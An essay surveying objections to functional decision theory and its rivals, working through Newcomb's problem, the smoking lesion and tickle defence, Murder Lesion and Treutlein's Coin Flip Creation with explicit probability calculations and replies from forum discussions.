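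FDT can count a forecast as dependent on the agent's procedure even if the predictor simulates no one. Levinstein and Soares suppose that Death looks in an appointment book that lists where everyone will be. If the book is reliable, they say, it lists Damascus because the agent's procedure outputs staying in Damascus. They treat some traits in the same way. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to press a button that kills all psychopaths, and is confident that only a psychopath would press it. If being a psychopath consists in being disposed to do such things, then whether she is one depends on her procedure, even if she was born that way. This test is much broader than "the predictor runs a copy of me", and its limits are hard to state. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that they need a more general theory of when a prediction depends on the agent's procedure.

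MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that most predictors would not run anything like the agent's decision procedure. One might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English both. Another might know how the agent behaved in the past, or might have painted the transparent box her favourite colour. If he is right, FDT recommends taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem. Yet the appeal of taking one box was supposed to motivate the theory, and MacAskill doubts that this appeal ever depended on how the predictor worked.

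Several readers who replied to the essay were willing to take both boxes when the predictor goes by nationality. A Scot who does so still gets the million, plus the thousand. The researcher Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft, suggested that even here the prediction might depend somewhat on the choice. Suppose a tenth of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that shapes how they choose. If one of them had chosen differently, the others might have too, though perhaps too few to change the prediction. MacAskill's example of past behaviour is harder to classify, because the procedure that produced that behaviour may also produce the present choice.

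### A small change in the predictor

MacAskill also objects that a trivial difference can flip FDT's advice. Suppose some physical condition inclines people to take one box and also, by a separate route, puts money in the box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that an observer checks for the condition and puts the money in the box for people who have it. MacAskill assumes that FDT would now recommend taking one box, and finds this arbitrary. But the observer works just as the eye-colour predictor does, so FDT would still recommend taking both.

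His other version is harder to answer. In it, the condition becomes more and more complicated until it amounts to a model of the player's reasoning. At some point FDT must switch from taking both boxes to taking one, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much.

Demski replied that CDT has such switches too. If a coin decides which of two causal structures is in place, a slight change in the coin's bias can reverse CDT's advice, even if the overall correlation between acts and states stays the same. Another reader compared this to choosing between two hotels as the price of one gradually rises. At some point an imperceptible increase makes the traveller choose the other.

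But the two hotels are almost equally good at the point where the traveller switches. MacAskill's player faces a much bigger jump, from losing $1,000 by taking one box to gaining $979,000 if the predictor is 99 percent reliable.

An agent who is unsure how the predictor works can avoid the jump. The general form of Levinstein and Soares's formula averages over all the graphs she thinks might be right. The value of taking one box rises smoothly with her confidence that the predictor models her procedure, and it overtakes the value of taking both when that confidence reaches 1 in 980. A causal decision theorist who suspects that her choice influences the contents has the same threshold. But averaging doesn't help an agent who knows exactly how the predictor works. She can avoid the jump only if dependence itself comes in degrees, and Levinstein and Soares say that nobody has a full theory of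 how similar two procedures must be.

### Which process computes what

There may not even be a fact about which procedure a physical process runs. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. It might compute the negative of each sum, or it might compute the same sums as ours in a notation where a minus sign marks positive numbers. MacAskill thinks the physical facts alone do not determine which description is correct. If so, they do not determine whether a predictor ran the agent's procedure either. With enough freedom in labelling the states of a process, part of the US economy might compute FDT, and an agent would then have to consider how her choice of boxes affects the economy.

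One reader answered that the labels don't matter as long as they match up. If the simulation outputs "deux boîtes" when the player outputs "two boxes", the player can still work out what each choice would lead to. Demski granted that a good theory must exclude the economy, but thought we need facts about computation anyway. Anyone who believes that suffering depends on which computations a brain performs has to assume such facts exist.

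Replies to MacAskill were still appearing in August 2025 on LessWrong, where much of the discussion of FDT takes place, and the dispute resumed at the end of June 2026. Critics argued that a predictor hardly ever runs an exact copy of the player, so applying FDT requires knowing how one mathematical function would have behaved if a different function had given another output. They saw no fact that could settle this and concluded that FDT has no definite answer even in Newcomb's problem.

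In early July, the defence tried to do without such facts. It treated two processes as equivalent if some relabelling of inputs and outputs turns one into the other, so the two calculators are equivalent. The agent looks for equivalences she can identify and use, and follows CDT if she finds none. Nobody has found a usable equivalence between a player and the economy. The agent takes both boxes if the predictor bases its prediction on her nationality, and one box if it simulates her. If she can tell whether she is inside the simulation, she takes one box inside it and both outside, and gets $1,001,000.

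This makes FDT easier to apply, and it explains why the advice changes as the predictor gets better. But the agent still has to judge whether the other process would have behaved differently if she had acted differently, which is the question the theory was meant to answer.

### If the function had given another output

Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects to how the theory uses this "if". A function's outputs are mathematically necessary, so if the agent's procedure outputs "one box", supposing that it outputs "both" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Schwarz had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and published parts of the report after the journal rejected the paper.

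Mathematicians make false suppositions when they prove something by contradiction, and they accept whatever follows. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so FDT agents who reasoned this way could conclude both that the opaque box would be empty if their procedure output "both" and that it would hold a million. An agent who makes the supposition also presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, which rules the supposition out, so her probabilities are no longer consistent. It is also unclear how much she should keep fixed, such as her procedure's answers to other problems.

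Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't suppose that she is the kind of person who takes both boxes. Such people are possible, so she wouldn't have to suppose anything mathematically impossible.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for determining what subjunctively depends on what, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Their formula takes the graph as given. They point out that mathematicians reason sensibly about unsettled conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation must be impossible. A deliberating agent is in a similar position, since she doesn't yet know what her procedure will output. She can ask what she would expect to find in the box if she learned that the output was "both".

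But this is how EDT evaluates an option. Demski acknowledges that the best methods for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements have so far produced something closer in spirit to EDT, which agrees with FDT in some problems but not in general. FDT cannot yet derive the graph it needs to treat a simulation differently from eye colour.

Demski doubts that CDT is much better off. If a robot repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself, it may learn more easily that it controls the simulation than that the two run on separate computers. Still, causal decision theorists can point to a developed account of how to discover causes by observation and experiment, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that their own theory has no counterpart.

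### Sticking to the procedure

FDT agents also use observations unusually, to determine which input their procedure has received but not to rule out states of the world. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if it predicts that the player will leave the thousand on seeing both boxes full. Under CDT and EDT, a player who sees the million should take both boxes. Under FDT, she should leave the thousand, because players whose procedure outputs "both" hardly ever see the million.

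MacAskill uses this kind of predictor in *Bomb*, a case meant as an objection to FDT. A player must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left is free, but the predictor put a bomb in it if it forecast that she would take Right. The predictor made its forecast by simulating her, and it errs once in a trillion trillion times. She sees a bomb in Left, and the predictor has left a note saying that it forecast Right. She is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn what she did. According to MacAskill, FDT implies that she should take Left and burn to death. He thinks that on any acceptable theory, someone who is certain of each option's outcome should choose the option with the best outcome.

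Demski defends taking Left by using the probabilities from before the prediction. A player whose procedure outputs "Left" saves $100 in exchange for a 1 in 10<sup>24</sup> chance of burning, which is a good bargain unless she values her life at more than $10<sup>26</sup>. Demski compares MacAskill's objection to a gambler's complaint that a good bet looks foolish now that it has lost.

Another reader asked what the simulated player saw. If she saw no bomb, she was responding to a different input from the real player, who does see one. The real player can then take Right without affecting the forecast, so the case counts against FDT only if the simulated player also saw a bomb.

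Schwarz describes a man deciding whether to have children, a case that involves no bomb or numerical error rate. The man knows that children would make his life miserable, and he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT ruled out having children, he might well not exist. He would rather exist miserably than not at all, so under FDT he should have children. If he does, he ends up worse off than a CDT agent in the same position, who can choose not to have them.

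Yudkowsky and Soares often argue that FDT agents end up with more. Schwarz replies that FDT agents may do better over a lifetime, because people who expect them to resist will blackmail them less often, but that once the blackmailer has made a demand, the CDT agent does better by paying. Schwarz adds that we can get CDT agents to cooperate by changing what they want. For example, a twin who cares as much about her twin's winnings as her own will cooperate under CDT.

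MacAskill would judge acts and people separately. Defecting can be the right act even if the right kind of person to be is someone who cooperates, for instance because others can tell what kind of person she is. Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), proposes treating the disputed advice as cooperation with one's past self rather than as decision theory. This suits the player who sees the bomb, since she would have wanted to commit to Left before the prediction. It fits the two identical programs less well, because Carlsmith's argument for cooperating does not appeal to any earlier commitment and works equally well if the program first considers the matter after being copied.

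## A gene that affects both the choice and the outcome

A choice can be correlated with a state of the world even if nobody has predicted the choice or copied the agent's reasoning. In the smoking lesion, a case that *Cheating Death in Damascus* traces to a 1980 book by Brian Skyrms, a gene makes people want to smoke and separately gives them lung cancer. Smoking itself is harmless. (The name comes from versions with a brain lesion instead of a gene.) The agent slightly prefers smoking to not smoking and very much wants to avoid cancer. Should she smoke?

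smoking ← urge ← gene → cancer

This is Cheryl's problem with cigarettes instead of bananas. Under CDT the agent should smoke, because smoking does not affect whether she has the gene. FDT gives the same answer, as the Alignment Forum's entry *smoking lesion* notes. EDT seems to advise against smoking, because smokers are more likely to have the gene. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a discussion of a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, remarks that almost everyone thinks this is the wrong advice. Ahmed defends EDT but also thinks the agent should smoke, and he denies that EDT advises against it. His reason depends on the smoker being able to feel her urge, so Cheryl could not have used it, because she can't detect her potassium deficiency.

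### Feeling the urge

The story usually comes without figures, so let us add some. One person in five has the gene, and all of them get cancer, while nobody else does. The urge to smoke affects 90 percent of people with the gene and 10 percent of the rest. Of those who feel it, 80 percent smoke, and of those who don't, 10 percent smoke, in both cases regardless of the gene. The chance that someone has the gene is then:

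| | If she smokes | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Among all people | 52% | 8% |
| Among people with the urge | 69% | 69% |
| Among people without it | 3% | 3% |

Let smoking be worth 1 and cancer −20. An agent who uses the first row values smoking at about −9.4 and abstaining at −1.5, so EDT recommends abstaining. But if she notices that she has the urge to smoke, her probability of having the gene rises from 20 to 69 percent before she decides. Smoking would then give her no further evidence about the gene. She now values smoking at about −12.8 and abstaining at −13.8, so EDT recommends smoking. Smoking is also better by 1 if she notices that she has no urge.

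This is the *tickle defence* of EDT. The name comes from imagining a bodily sign, such as a tickle in the little finger, that accompanies the hidden state. The philosopher Ellery Eells gave the argument a general form in the early 1980s, which Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out in symbols. Let T be a full description of what the agent believes and wants. Eells assumed that a common cause can make a rational person act only by affecting her beliefs and desires. Once these are given, the gene makes no further difference to whether she smokes:

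Pr(smokes | T and gene) = Pr(smokes | T and no gene)

If the gene is no evidence about the act, the act is no evidence about the gene:

Pr(gene | T and smokes) = Pr(gene | T and doesn't smoke)

The agent knows T and has already taken it into account, so her probability of cancer is the same whether or not she smokes, and EDT and CDT give the same answer. Eells called T a "metatickle" because an agent may know what she believes and wants without feeling any particular sensation.

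The figures of 52 and 8 percent are still correct for a stranger who knows only whether she smokes, but she knows more about herself than the stranger does.

### What the agent has to know

The defence works only if the gene affects the agent's choice solely through her beliefs and desires, and she knows what these are.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Soda* (2010) removes the second. Each subject in a trial drinks one of two sodas without knowing which. One soda creates a strong but entirely subconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other does the same for vanilla. Subjects who drank the chocolate soda will get $1,000,000, and anyone who picks vanilla ice cream gets $1,000. Suppose each soda is equally likely and 90 percent of subjects pick the matching flavour. Under EDT, choosing chocolate is then worth $900,000 and choosing vanilla is worth $101,000. Under CDT, the subject should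 choose vanilla for the extra $1,000. She cannot use the tickle defence, because she cannot notice a subconscious desire.

The forum essay *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, which works through these figures, objects that the defence also changes the original story, by replacing a gene that makes people choose to smoke with one that makes them feel like smoking. Levinstein and Soares avoid the smoking lesion for a related reason. It threatens EDT only if the agent is unsure of her own desires, so they prefer the letter about termites, where introspection doesn't help.

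Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent could use the defence, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Such a person may be influenced by something besides her beliefs and desires, or may be unable to tell how strong those are. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that CDT is demanding too, since an ordinary agent may struggle to weigh every relevant hypothesis about what causes what. He says we should compare the best version of each theory. He adds that someone can know her desires without being able to put them into words.

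This is a fair way to compare ideal agents, but it does not quite answer Lewis. In the smoking case, a CDT agent needs no self-knowledge, because smoking is better by one unit whatever her probability of having the gene. An EDT agent who can't detect her own urges will give up smoking for no benefit.

### Whether the statistics apply to her

Even an agent who doesn't know herself well can ask whether the people in the statistics decided the way she is deciding. Knab, who used the desert cash machine to raise this question about Newcomb's problem, also gives more ordinary examples. Suppose heavy drinkers tend to have a high IQ because one gene causes both. A man who has never enjoyed alcohol reads about this and forces himself to drink. His drinking is surely no evidence that he is clever, since the people with the gene drank for other reasons. Knab's test is to ask what you would do if you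 had never heard of the correlation. By the same test, someone who would have smoked, but abstains after reading about the gene, is not like the abstainers in the study, most of whom had no urge to smoke.

Knab thinks Eells missed that the reluctant drinker's current beliefs and desires incline him to drink but are no sign of a high IQ. But a full description of them would include his reason for drinking, which the people with the gene did not share, so Eells could reach the same verdict. Knab adds a question that the agent can answer more easily than "what exactly do I want, and how strongly?"

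The essay on ice cream also concludes that abstaining is pointless if the people in the study had never heard of the gene. It gives a different answer if they knew everything the agent knows, because some of them may then have abstained for exactly her reasons, and the results already include those people.

One reader replied that the correlation shows that few subjects followed CDT or EDT. If most had followed CDT, or most had followed EDT, they would have picked the same flavour whichever soda they drank, and their choices could not have matched their sodas 90 percent of the time. An agent who follows either theory must therefore be an exception. The essay's author answered that the soda might affect which theory a subject finds convincing, so being drawn to EDT would be evidence about which soda an agent drank. Eells had considered this kind of cause but set it aside because an agent will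 think her training and the rest of her make-up affect her reasoning far more. A gene for accepting EDT is possible, but a study of ordinary smokers gives no reason to think one exists.

Knab goes further and argues that EDT recommends taking the $1,000 from the cash machine even after a second group of people, who all knew about the first, have refused it and received the million. He reasons that these people must share a tendency to refuse once they know of the correlation, and that a committed follower of EDT lacks this tendency because EDT recommended taking the money when only the first group had chosen. I think this is mistaken, because she now has evidence about people who knew what she knows, and EDT's earlier recommendation did not take that evidence into account. If some of them reasoned as she does, their results are relevant to her.

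### Deliberating until the correlation disappears

Skyrms found a different problem with the defence. He used Newcomb's problem to show that even an agent who learns about herself as she deliberates may get stuck before the correlation disappears. Suppose her choice gives her less evidence about the million as she becomes surer what she will do, as with Jeffrey's urn. An EDT agent who leans towards one box becomes surer of taking it, until the million is only 0.001 more probable given one box than given both. If she became any surer, taking both boxes would look better and she would start to waver. But wavering would strengthen the correlation, and taking one box would look better again. She ends up almost certain, but never completely certain, that she will take one box, whereas the tickle defence was supposed to lead her to take both.

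Huttegger changes one assumption. In his model the correlation weakens because the agent keeps learning about her own inclinations, even when the two options are tied, so she doesn't stay at the tie. She may lean towards taking one box at first, but once the difference falls below 0.001 she starts to favour taking both, and she eventually becomes certain that she will. The exact speed of each process doesn't matter, as long as nothing stops the correlation from weakening.

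Huttegger accepts that deliberation may not remove the correlation completely. Some correlation will remain if the agent believes that the predictor knows something about how she makes decisions that she can't discover by thinking. Since she already has access to her beliefs and desires, she must then believe that something else helps determine what she does. Huttegger concludes that the theories conflict only for an agent who expects "not to be fully effective as an agent".

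A smoker of this kind might decide not to smoke and still suspect that the gene will make her smoke. The predictor with the error coin puts a player in the same position, because its private forecast matches whatever she finally does, including a last-second slip that her reasons would not explain. So Huttegger's result still allows the standard Newcomb problem, but only for an agent who believes she might not act as she decides.

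### Murder Lesion

In the smoking lesion, smoking is better whether or not the agent has the gene. In 2007 Andy Egan published, as an objection to CDT, a case in which the better choice depends on whether the agent has a lesion. Levinstein and Soares use Joyce's version, which gives figures. A citizen who cares only about the good of her country is aiming a gun at Alfred, a despot. Killing him would improve life there, but if she shoots and misses, he will make it much worse. One person in five has a brain lesion that steadies the nerve but makes the hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80 percent shoot, and they always miss. Of the others, only 10 percent shoot, and they always hit.

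| | Lesion (0.2) | No lesion (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Shoots | −30 | 10 |
| Doesn't shoot | 0 | 0 |

Most people who shoot have the lesion, although most people don't:

Pr(lesion | shoots) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 = 2/3

The two theories therefore value shooting very differently:

EDT: 2/3 × (−30) + 1/3 × 10 = −16.7

CDT: 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2

Not shooting is worth 0, so she should hold her fire under EDT and shoot under CDT.

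But CDT's verdict does not last. The value of shooting under CDT is 10 − 40 × Pr(lesion), which is positive only while she gives the lesion a probability below 1/4. As she becomes more confident that she will shoot, she gets evidence that she has the lesion:

| Confidence that she will shoot | Probability of lesion | Value of shooting under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 7.9 |
| 24% | 20% | 2 |
| 32% | 25% | 0 |
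| 50% | 36% | −4.4 |
| 100% | 67% | −16.7 |

Such a change did not affect the verdict in Cheryl's case, but here it reverses the verdict. Under CDT, the citizen should not shoot once she has decided to shoot, and should shoot once she has decided not to.

Egan objected that CDT recommends an act that the agent confidently expects to make things worse. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, answers that CDT never recommends such an act given the agent's beliefs at the time. It endorses shooting while she thinks the lesion unlikely, but by the time she expects to shoot and miss, it endorses not shooting. On Armendt's view, Egan took the advice that suited the agent's earlier beliefs and applied it to her later ones. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, also thinks the objection fails, though he opposes CDT. He argues that Egan's examples give no reason to reject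 the theory beyond any that the familiar Newcomb problems already give.

Armendt's reply seems right, but it leaves the CDT agent at the point where the two options are tied, and there she may choose either. Levinstein and Soares think this is still a bad result. They imagine a nearly perfect correlation, so that almost everyone who shoots has the lesion and almost nobody else does. The options are then tied when she is 25 percent confident that she will shoot. (They give 25 percent for a correlation of any strength, but Joyce's figures give 32 percent.) If CDT agents shoot a quarter of the time and nearly always miss, they average −7.5, while people who never shoot get 0.

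This assumes that the lesion affects how CDT agents break the tie. If they toss a coin, the lesion is no more common among those who shoot than among everyone else, and each shot is worth 2 on average.

The tickle defence makes EDT and CDT agree here, as it did over smoking, but now they recommend the opposite of what the citizen will do. Suppose that nerve alone determines who shoots, and that she knows whether she has it. If she has the nerve, she probably has the lesion too, so both theories recommend holding her fire. If she lacks the nerve, both recommend shooting, which she can't bring herself to do.

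If she can't tell, the result depends on how the correlation weakens as she deliberates. Khan shows this for the problem of escaping Death in Damascus, and notes that Murder Lesion has a similar structure. At first, the probability of the lesion is 67 percent given that she shoots and 5 percent given that she doesn't. If these move towards each other at the same rate, as in the version Khan finds most plausible, they meet at 36 percent and an EDT agent doesn't shoot. If they both settle at the population's 20 percent, she shoots. So Huttegger's result for Newcomb's problem, that the details of deliberation make no difference, does not extend to Murder Lesion.

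### When the lesion bypasses deliberation

An FDT agent intervenes on the output of her decision procedure. Levinstein and Soares point out that the lesion cannot change this output, because the procedure is a fixed function of its inputs. Yet the lesion does change how often people shoot, so it must influence the act by a route that bypasses the procedure. The story includes no description of this route.

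Levinstein and Soares suppose that everyone is wired either to shoot or to hold fire, and that people with the lesion are more likely to be wired to shoot. With probability y the wiring takes over, whatever the person has decided. Otherwise she does what FDT recommends. Since y is the same for everyone, 20 percent of the people whose wiring doesn't take over have the lesion, as in the whole population. Among them, shooting isn't correlated with the lesion, and shooting is worth 2. A recommendation to shoot makes a difference only when the wiring doesn't take over, so it adds 2 × (1 − y) on average. FDT therefore recommends shooting, although people who shoot do worse on average than people who don't. Levinstein and Soares attribute that difference to the wiring, which no advice could change.

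Joyce's figures fit this model if y is 0.9, eight in nine people with the lesion are wired to shoot, and one in nine of the others are, but only if everyone who was free to decide chose not to shoot. If they had all followed FDT and shot, the shooting rates with and without the lesion would have added up to at least 100 percent, whereas Joyce's add up to 90. The statistics must therefore come from people who mostly did not follow FDT. A newcomer who follows FDT adds 0.2 by shooting.

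An agent who knows that her own deliberation will determine her choice should shoot under all three theories. She gives the lesion a probability of 20 percent whichever act she considers, so shooting has a value of 2 even under EDT. The theories disagree only if she suspects that her wiring will determine her choice instead, the kind of self-doubt Huttegger describes.

Levinstein and Soares allow that the answer may change if the story is filled in differently. Suppose, for instance, that 80 percent of people with the lesion and 10 percent of the rest shoot automatically, and that everyone else deliberates and has so far refrained. This also produces Joyce's figures. But now an agent who finds that she is free to decide has evidence that she lacks the lesion. Her probability of having it falls to about 5 percent, and shooting is worth 7.9.

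## A coin flip that determines how the agent is made

A lesion that takes over someone's trigger finger bypasses her reasoning, but a hidden cause could also work through her reasoning, by affecting which decision theory she finds convincing. Oesterheld described a case that allows for this in *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*. In it, a study finds that most people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem have a certain gene, and that one-boxers don't. The predictor looks at the player's DNA instead of simulating her, and puts in the million if she lacks the gene.

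This *two-boxing gene* case has the same causal graph as the smoking lesion, with taking both boxes in place of smoking and an empty box in place of cancer. Oesterheld nevertheless expected most readers to take one box, and asked how the two cases differed. The replies were mostly about how the gene works. One reader would take one box only if people who took one box purely because of EDT also tended to lack the gene. Wei Dai, who proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT), an older relative of FDT that chooses whole policies in advance, suggested that the choice could matter. If followers of UDT take one box, the genes associated with taking both will be genes for compulsions or for other ways of deciding, which followers of UDT needn't have.

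### The coin

Johannes Treutlein devised the Coin Flip Creation problem in 2017 to remove this ambiguity. A completely reliable builder tells an agent that it made the agent after tossing a fair coin. If the coin landed heads, the builder made an agent that would take one box in this problem, and put the million in the opaque box. If it landed tails, the builder made an agent that would take both boxes, and left the opaque box empty. The agent doesn't know how the coin landed or how the builder ensured the choice. The builder may have installed EDT or CDT, or just added one fixed rule to an otherwise ordinary mind.

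act ← procedure ← coin → contents of the box

Under EDT, taking one box makes heads certain and taking both makes tails certain, so the values are $1,000,000 and $1,000. Under CDT, the agent uses the coin's probability of one half for both options:

One box: 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000

Both boxes: 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000

No group of agents in the story averages $501,000, since everyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000. A CDT agent that is sure it will follow CDT is certain the coin landed tails, so its expected payoffs drop to $0 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

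FDT gives the same advice as CDT. The coin is not a decision procedure, so the agent's computation can't determine how it fell. When an FDT agent intervenes on the output of its procedure, it deletes the arrow from the coin to that output, and the probability of the million stays at one half.

*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, by AlephNeil, defends a similar treatment of the smoking lesion. In this treatment, the lesion has partly written the agent's source code before the agent gets any control over it. A UDT agent deletes whatever is there, writes its own code, and ignores the correlation. Treutlein objects that deleting and rewriting are physical events too, so the coin may have determined how they turn out. An agent that "rewrites itself" and then takes both boxes is, by the rules, an agent that the builder made after tails. The objection seems right for the coin, where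 the rules allow no exceptions. It is less clearly right for the smoking lesion, because the smokers in the study may never have reasoned this way.

One reader noted that some versions of UDT would take one box. These agents look for proofs of statements such as "if I take one box, I get a million". The rules of the story imply this statement, and the agent can prove it without first proving how the coin landed.

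### Adding a simulation

In Treutlein's second version, the builder tosses the coin and makes the agent as before. The builder then simulates the agent's decision and puts in the million only if the simulated agent takes one box.

coin → procedure → simulation → contents of the box

The procedure also produces the act, as before. Heads still goes with one box and a million, and tails with both boxes and no million. But now the contents depend on what the agent's procedure outputs, so FDT changes its answer:

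| | First version: one box / both | Second version: one box / both |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | $1,000,000 / $1,000 | $1,000,000 / $1,000 |
| CDT | $500,000 / $501,000 | $500,000 / $501,000 |
| FDT | $500,000 / $501,000 | $1,000,000 / $1,000 |

Treutlein finds it strange that the best choice should change when the correlation and the payoffs stay the same. MacAskill raised much the same worry in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, using the example of the observer who checks for a physical condition. Heighn replies in *The omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #5* that the best choice should change only if the observer could somehow infer the agent's whole procedure from the condition and run it, which would make this Newcomb's problem.

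We can see what the simulation changes by letting the builder make mistakes. Suppose that one agent in ten comes out with the opposite disposition from the one the builder intended. These agents get:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, but takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Tails, but takes one box | $0 | $1,000,000 |

A heads agent that mistakenly takes both boxes gains $1,000 in the first version and loses $999,000 in the second. The correlations no longer match either, since the probability of the million given one box is 0.9 in the first version and 1 in the second. FDT's change of answer therefore reflects a real difference in what happens to agents that depart from the builder's plan.

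But if the builder never fails, there are no such agents. The two versions then differ only in what would happen to an agent the rules exclude, and a defender of EDT can reasonably ask why that should affect anyone's choice. CDT faced the same difficulty with the error coin in Newcomb's problem.

### Three teachers

Another reader argued that EDT deserves no credit for the million. Suppose the builder makes six children, three after heads and three after tails, and sends one of each kind to each of three teachers. One teaches CDT, one teaches EDT, and one teaches FDT or something like it. Both of the CDT teacher's pupils try to take both boxes. The tails child succeeds and gets $1,000, but the heads child finds that she has taken only one box and gets the million. Both of the EDT teacher's pupils try to take one box, but the tails child ends up with both and gets $1,000. Each pair, including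 the third teacher's, earns $1,001,000 in total, so the theory a child was taught doesn't explain why she gets the million.

Treutlein answers that teachers who could change the children's choices would break the correlation that the story stipulates. If the correlation holds, the builder must have allowed for the teachers, perhaps by ensuring that children made after heads would never find the case for taking two boxes convincing. Each child would then act as she wanted, for reasons she accepted, and learn from her choice how the coin had landed.

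This answer makes the story consistent, but it means that three of the six boxes contain a million however well anyone teaches. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, if a teacher persuades six pupils to take one box before an accurate predictor examines them, all six will get a million.

Treutlein suggests that the teachers would cause the same trouble in Newcomb's problem if the predictor had made its forecast ten years ago and the player had taken lessons since. The reader replies that the player should take one box if the predictor foresaw the lessons and her present choice. If it only predicted what her younger self would have done in an ordinary Newcomb's problem, her present reasoning has no link to what is in the boxes, and she should take both.

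Treutlein accepts that the choice doesn't affect how many agents get rich. If the toss is a quantum event and both results occur in different branches of the universe, half of the agents will find a million whatever this agent does. Under EDT, an agent that cares equally about all of them should be indifferent between the options. It should take one box only if it cares specifically about the agent it turns out to be.

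### Whether the agent has a choice

Many people say that such an agent has no choice. *No, EDT Did Not Get It Right All Along* develops this into an argument that the case isn't a decision problem. The builder makes the agent a one-boxer after heads and a two-boxer after tails, so the story already settles what the agent will do. In Newcomb's problem we can usefully ask which decision procedure we would want to have, because the predictor responds to it, but here the coin has settled which procedure the agent has. The essay rejects the second version for the same reason, even though that version includes a simulation.

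A reader of the essay proposed a test for agency. We can usually imagine an agent asking for advice and following it, but the builder has made sure that these agents will do the same thing whatever we tell them. Determinism alone wouldn't stop an agent from following advice, since a deterministic agent can still respond to a good argument. The essay's author was willing to call them agents if the builder had given them a decision theory that produced the required choice.

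Treutlein replies that physics determines everyone's choices, including those of a player in Newcomb's problem. Someone who knows that her choice is already determined still has to make it.

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, discusses a bet devised by Ahmed that supports part of this reply. An agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything it does. It can raise its arm or leave it down, and the payoff depends on whether yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, guarantees that the arm will stay down:

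| | Past guarantees arm down | Past doesn't guarantee it |
|---|---|---|
| Raises arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Leaves it down | $1 | −$10 |

Raising the arm is better by $9 in each column, and the agent has no influence over the past, so standard versions of CDT recommend raising it. But an agent that raises its arm is certain to lose $1, and one that leaves it down is certain to win $1. Kment agrees with Ahmed that the agent should leave its arm down. Kment thinks an agent should hold fixed everything its decision doesn't affect, including the laws, and so should ignore payoffs that these facts rule out, such as the $10 for raising the arm.

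Kment concludes that an agent should use EDT on the assumption that facts beyond its influence determine its act, and CDT on the assumption that they don't. For Coin Flip Creation, this gives EDT's figures, because the agent affects neither the coin nor the builder's success. The agent doesn't need to be certain of the story. Suppose it has confidence d that the builder fixed its choice, and otherwise thinks that the coin decided the contents but left the choice open. Kment's formula evaluates each option on the assumption that the facts beyond the agent's influence permit it. They permit one box if the builder fixed the choice and the coin landed heads, which has probability d/2, or if the choice is open, which has probability 1 − d. The weight on EDT's figure is therefore:

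w = (d/2) / (1 − d/2) = d / (2 − d)

The weight for taking both boxes is the same, and so:

One box: 1,000,000w + 500,000(1 − w)

Both boxes: 1,000w + 501,000(1 − w)

Taking one box is better if w is above 0.001, which requires d to be above about 0.002. So an agent should take one box if it gives the builder's story more than about a 1 in 500 chance.

A drawback of this view is that the answer to Newcomb's problem depends on physics. Even with an equally accurate predictor, a player should take one box if she is certain that facts beyond her influence determine her choice, and both if she is certain that they don't.

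The arm bet shows that advice can make sense even when the past has fixed the choice. But it doesn't fully answer the argument about the teachers, because a teacher who persuades more pupils to leave their arms down will have more winners, whereas no teacher can increase the number of full boxes in Coin Flip Creation.

### Which world the agent can exist in

Vladimir Nesov, who helped develop UDT, suggested that the choice might matter in another way if we treat the agent as an abstract procedure and whatever faces the boxes as one instance of it. If the procedure outputs "one box", the builder can't use it after tails, so some other agent will face the boxes then. The output determines which of the two worlds the procedure can exist in, though it has no effect on the coin.

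The value of each choice depends on whose money the agent cares about. If it counts only money that goes to instances of its own procedure, then before the toss a procedure that takes one box is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000, and one that takes both is worth 0.5 × $1,000 = $500. If it cares equally about whoever faces the boxes, both procedures are worth $500,500. Even then, Nesov thought taking one box was slightly better, because the other agent might use the million less well. He added that an agent told how the coin landed should make the choice that matches the result, since its procedure can then exist in both worlds.

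Treutlein wondered whether the same reasoning would stop a UDT agent from smoking in the smoking lesion problem, which would bring UDT very close to EDT. The reasoning would apply only if the gene and the choice excluded each other in the same way. In the usual version, people with and without the gene can run the same procedure, so an agent that chooses to smoke could still be in either group.

Nesov's suggestion also depends on how the builder works. If the builder picks from a stock of procedures, it has to work out what each one would output, and this links which one it picks to the agent's reasoning, much as the simulation does in the second version. If the builder adds a fixed rule to any mind, it doesn't need to consider how that mind would have reasoned.

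Heighn accepts this kind of link in a case where a predictor creates only people who it predicts will cut off their own legs. These people would rather live without legs than not exist. Heighn thinks they should cut off their legs, because the predictor ran their decision procedure before creating them. Heighn's opponent objects that people make decisions only once they exist, and by then nothing they do can prevent their existence.

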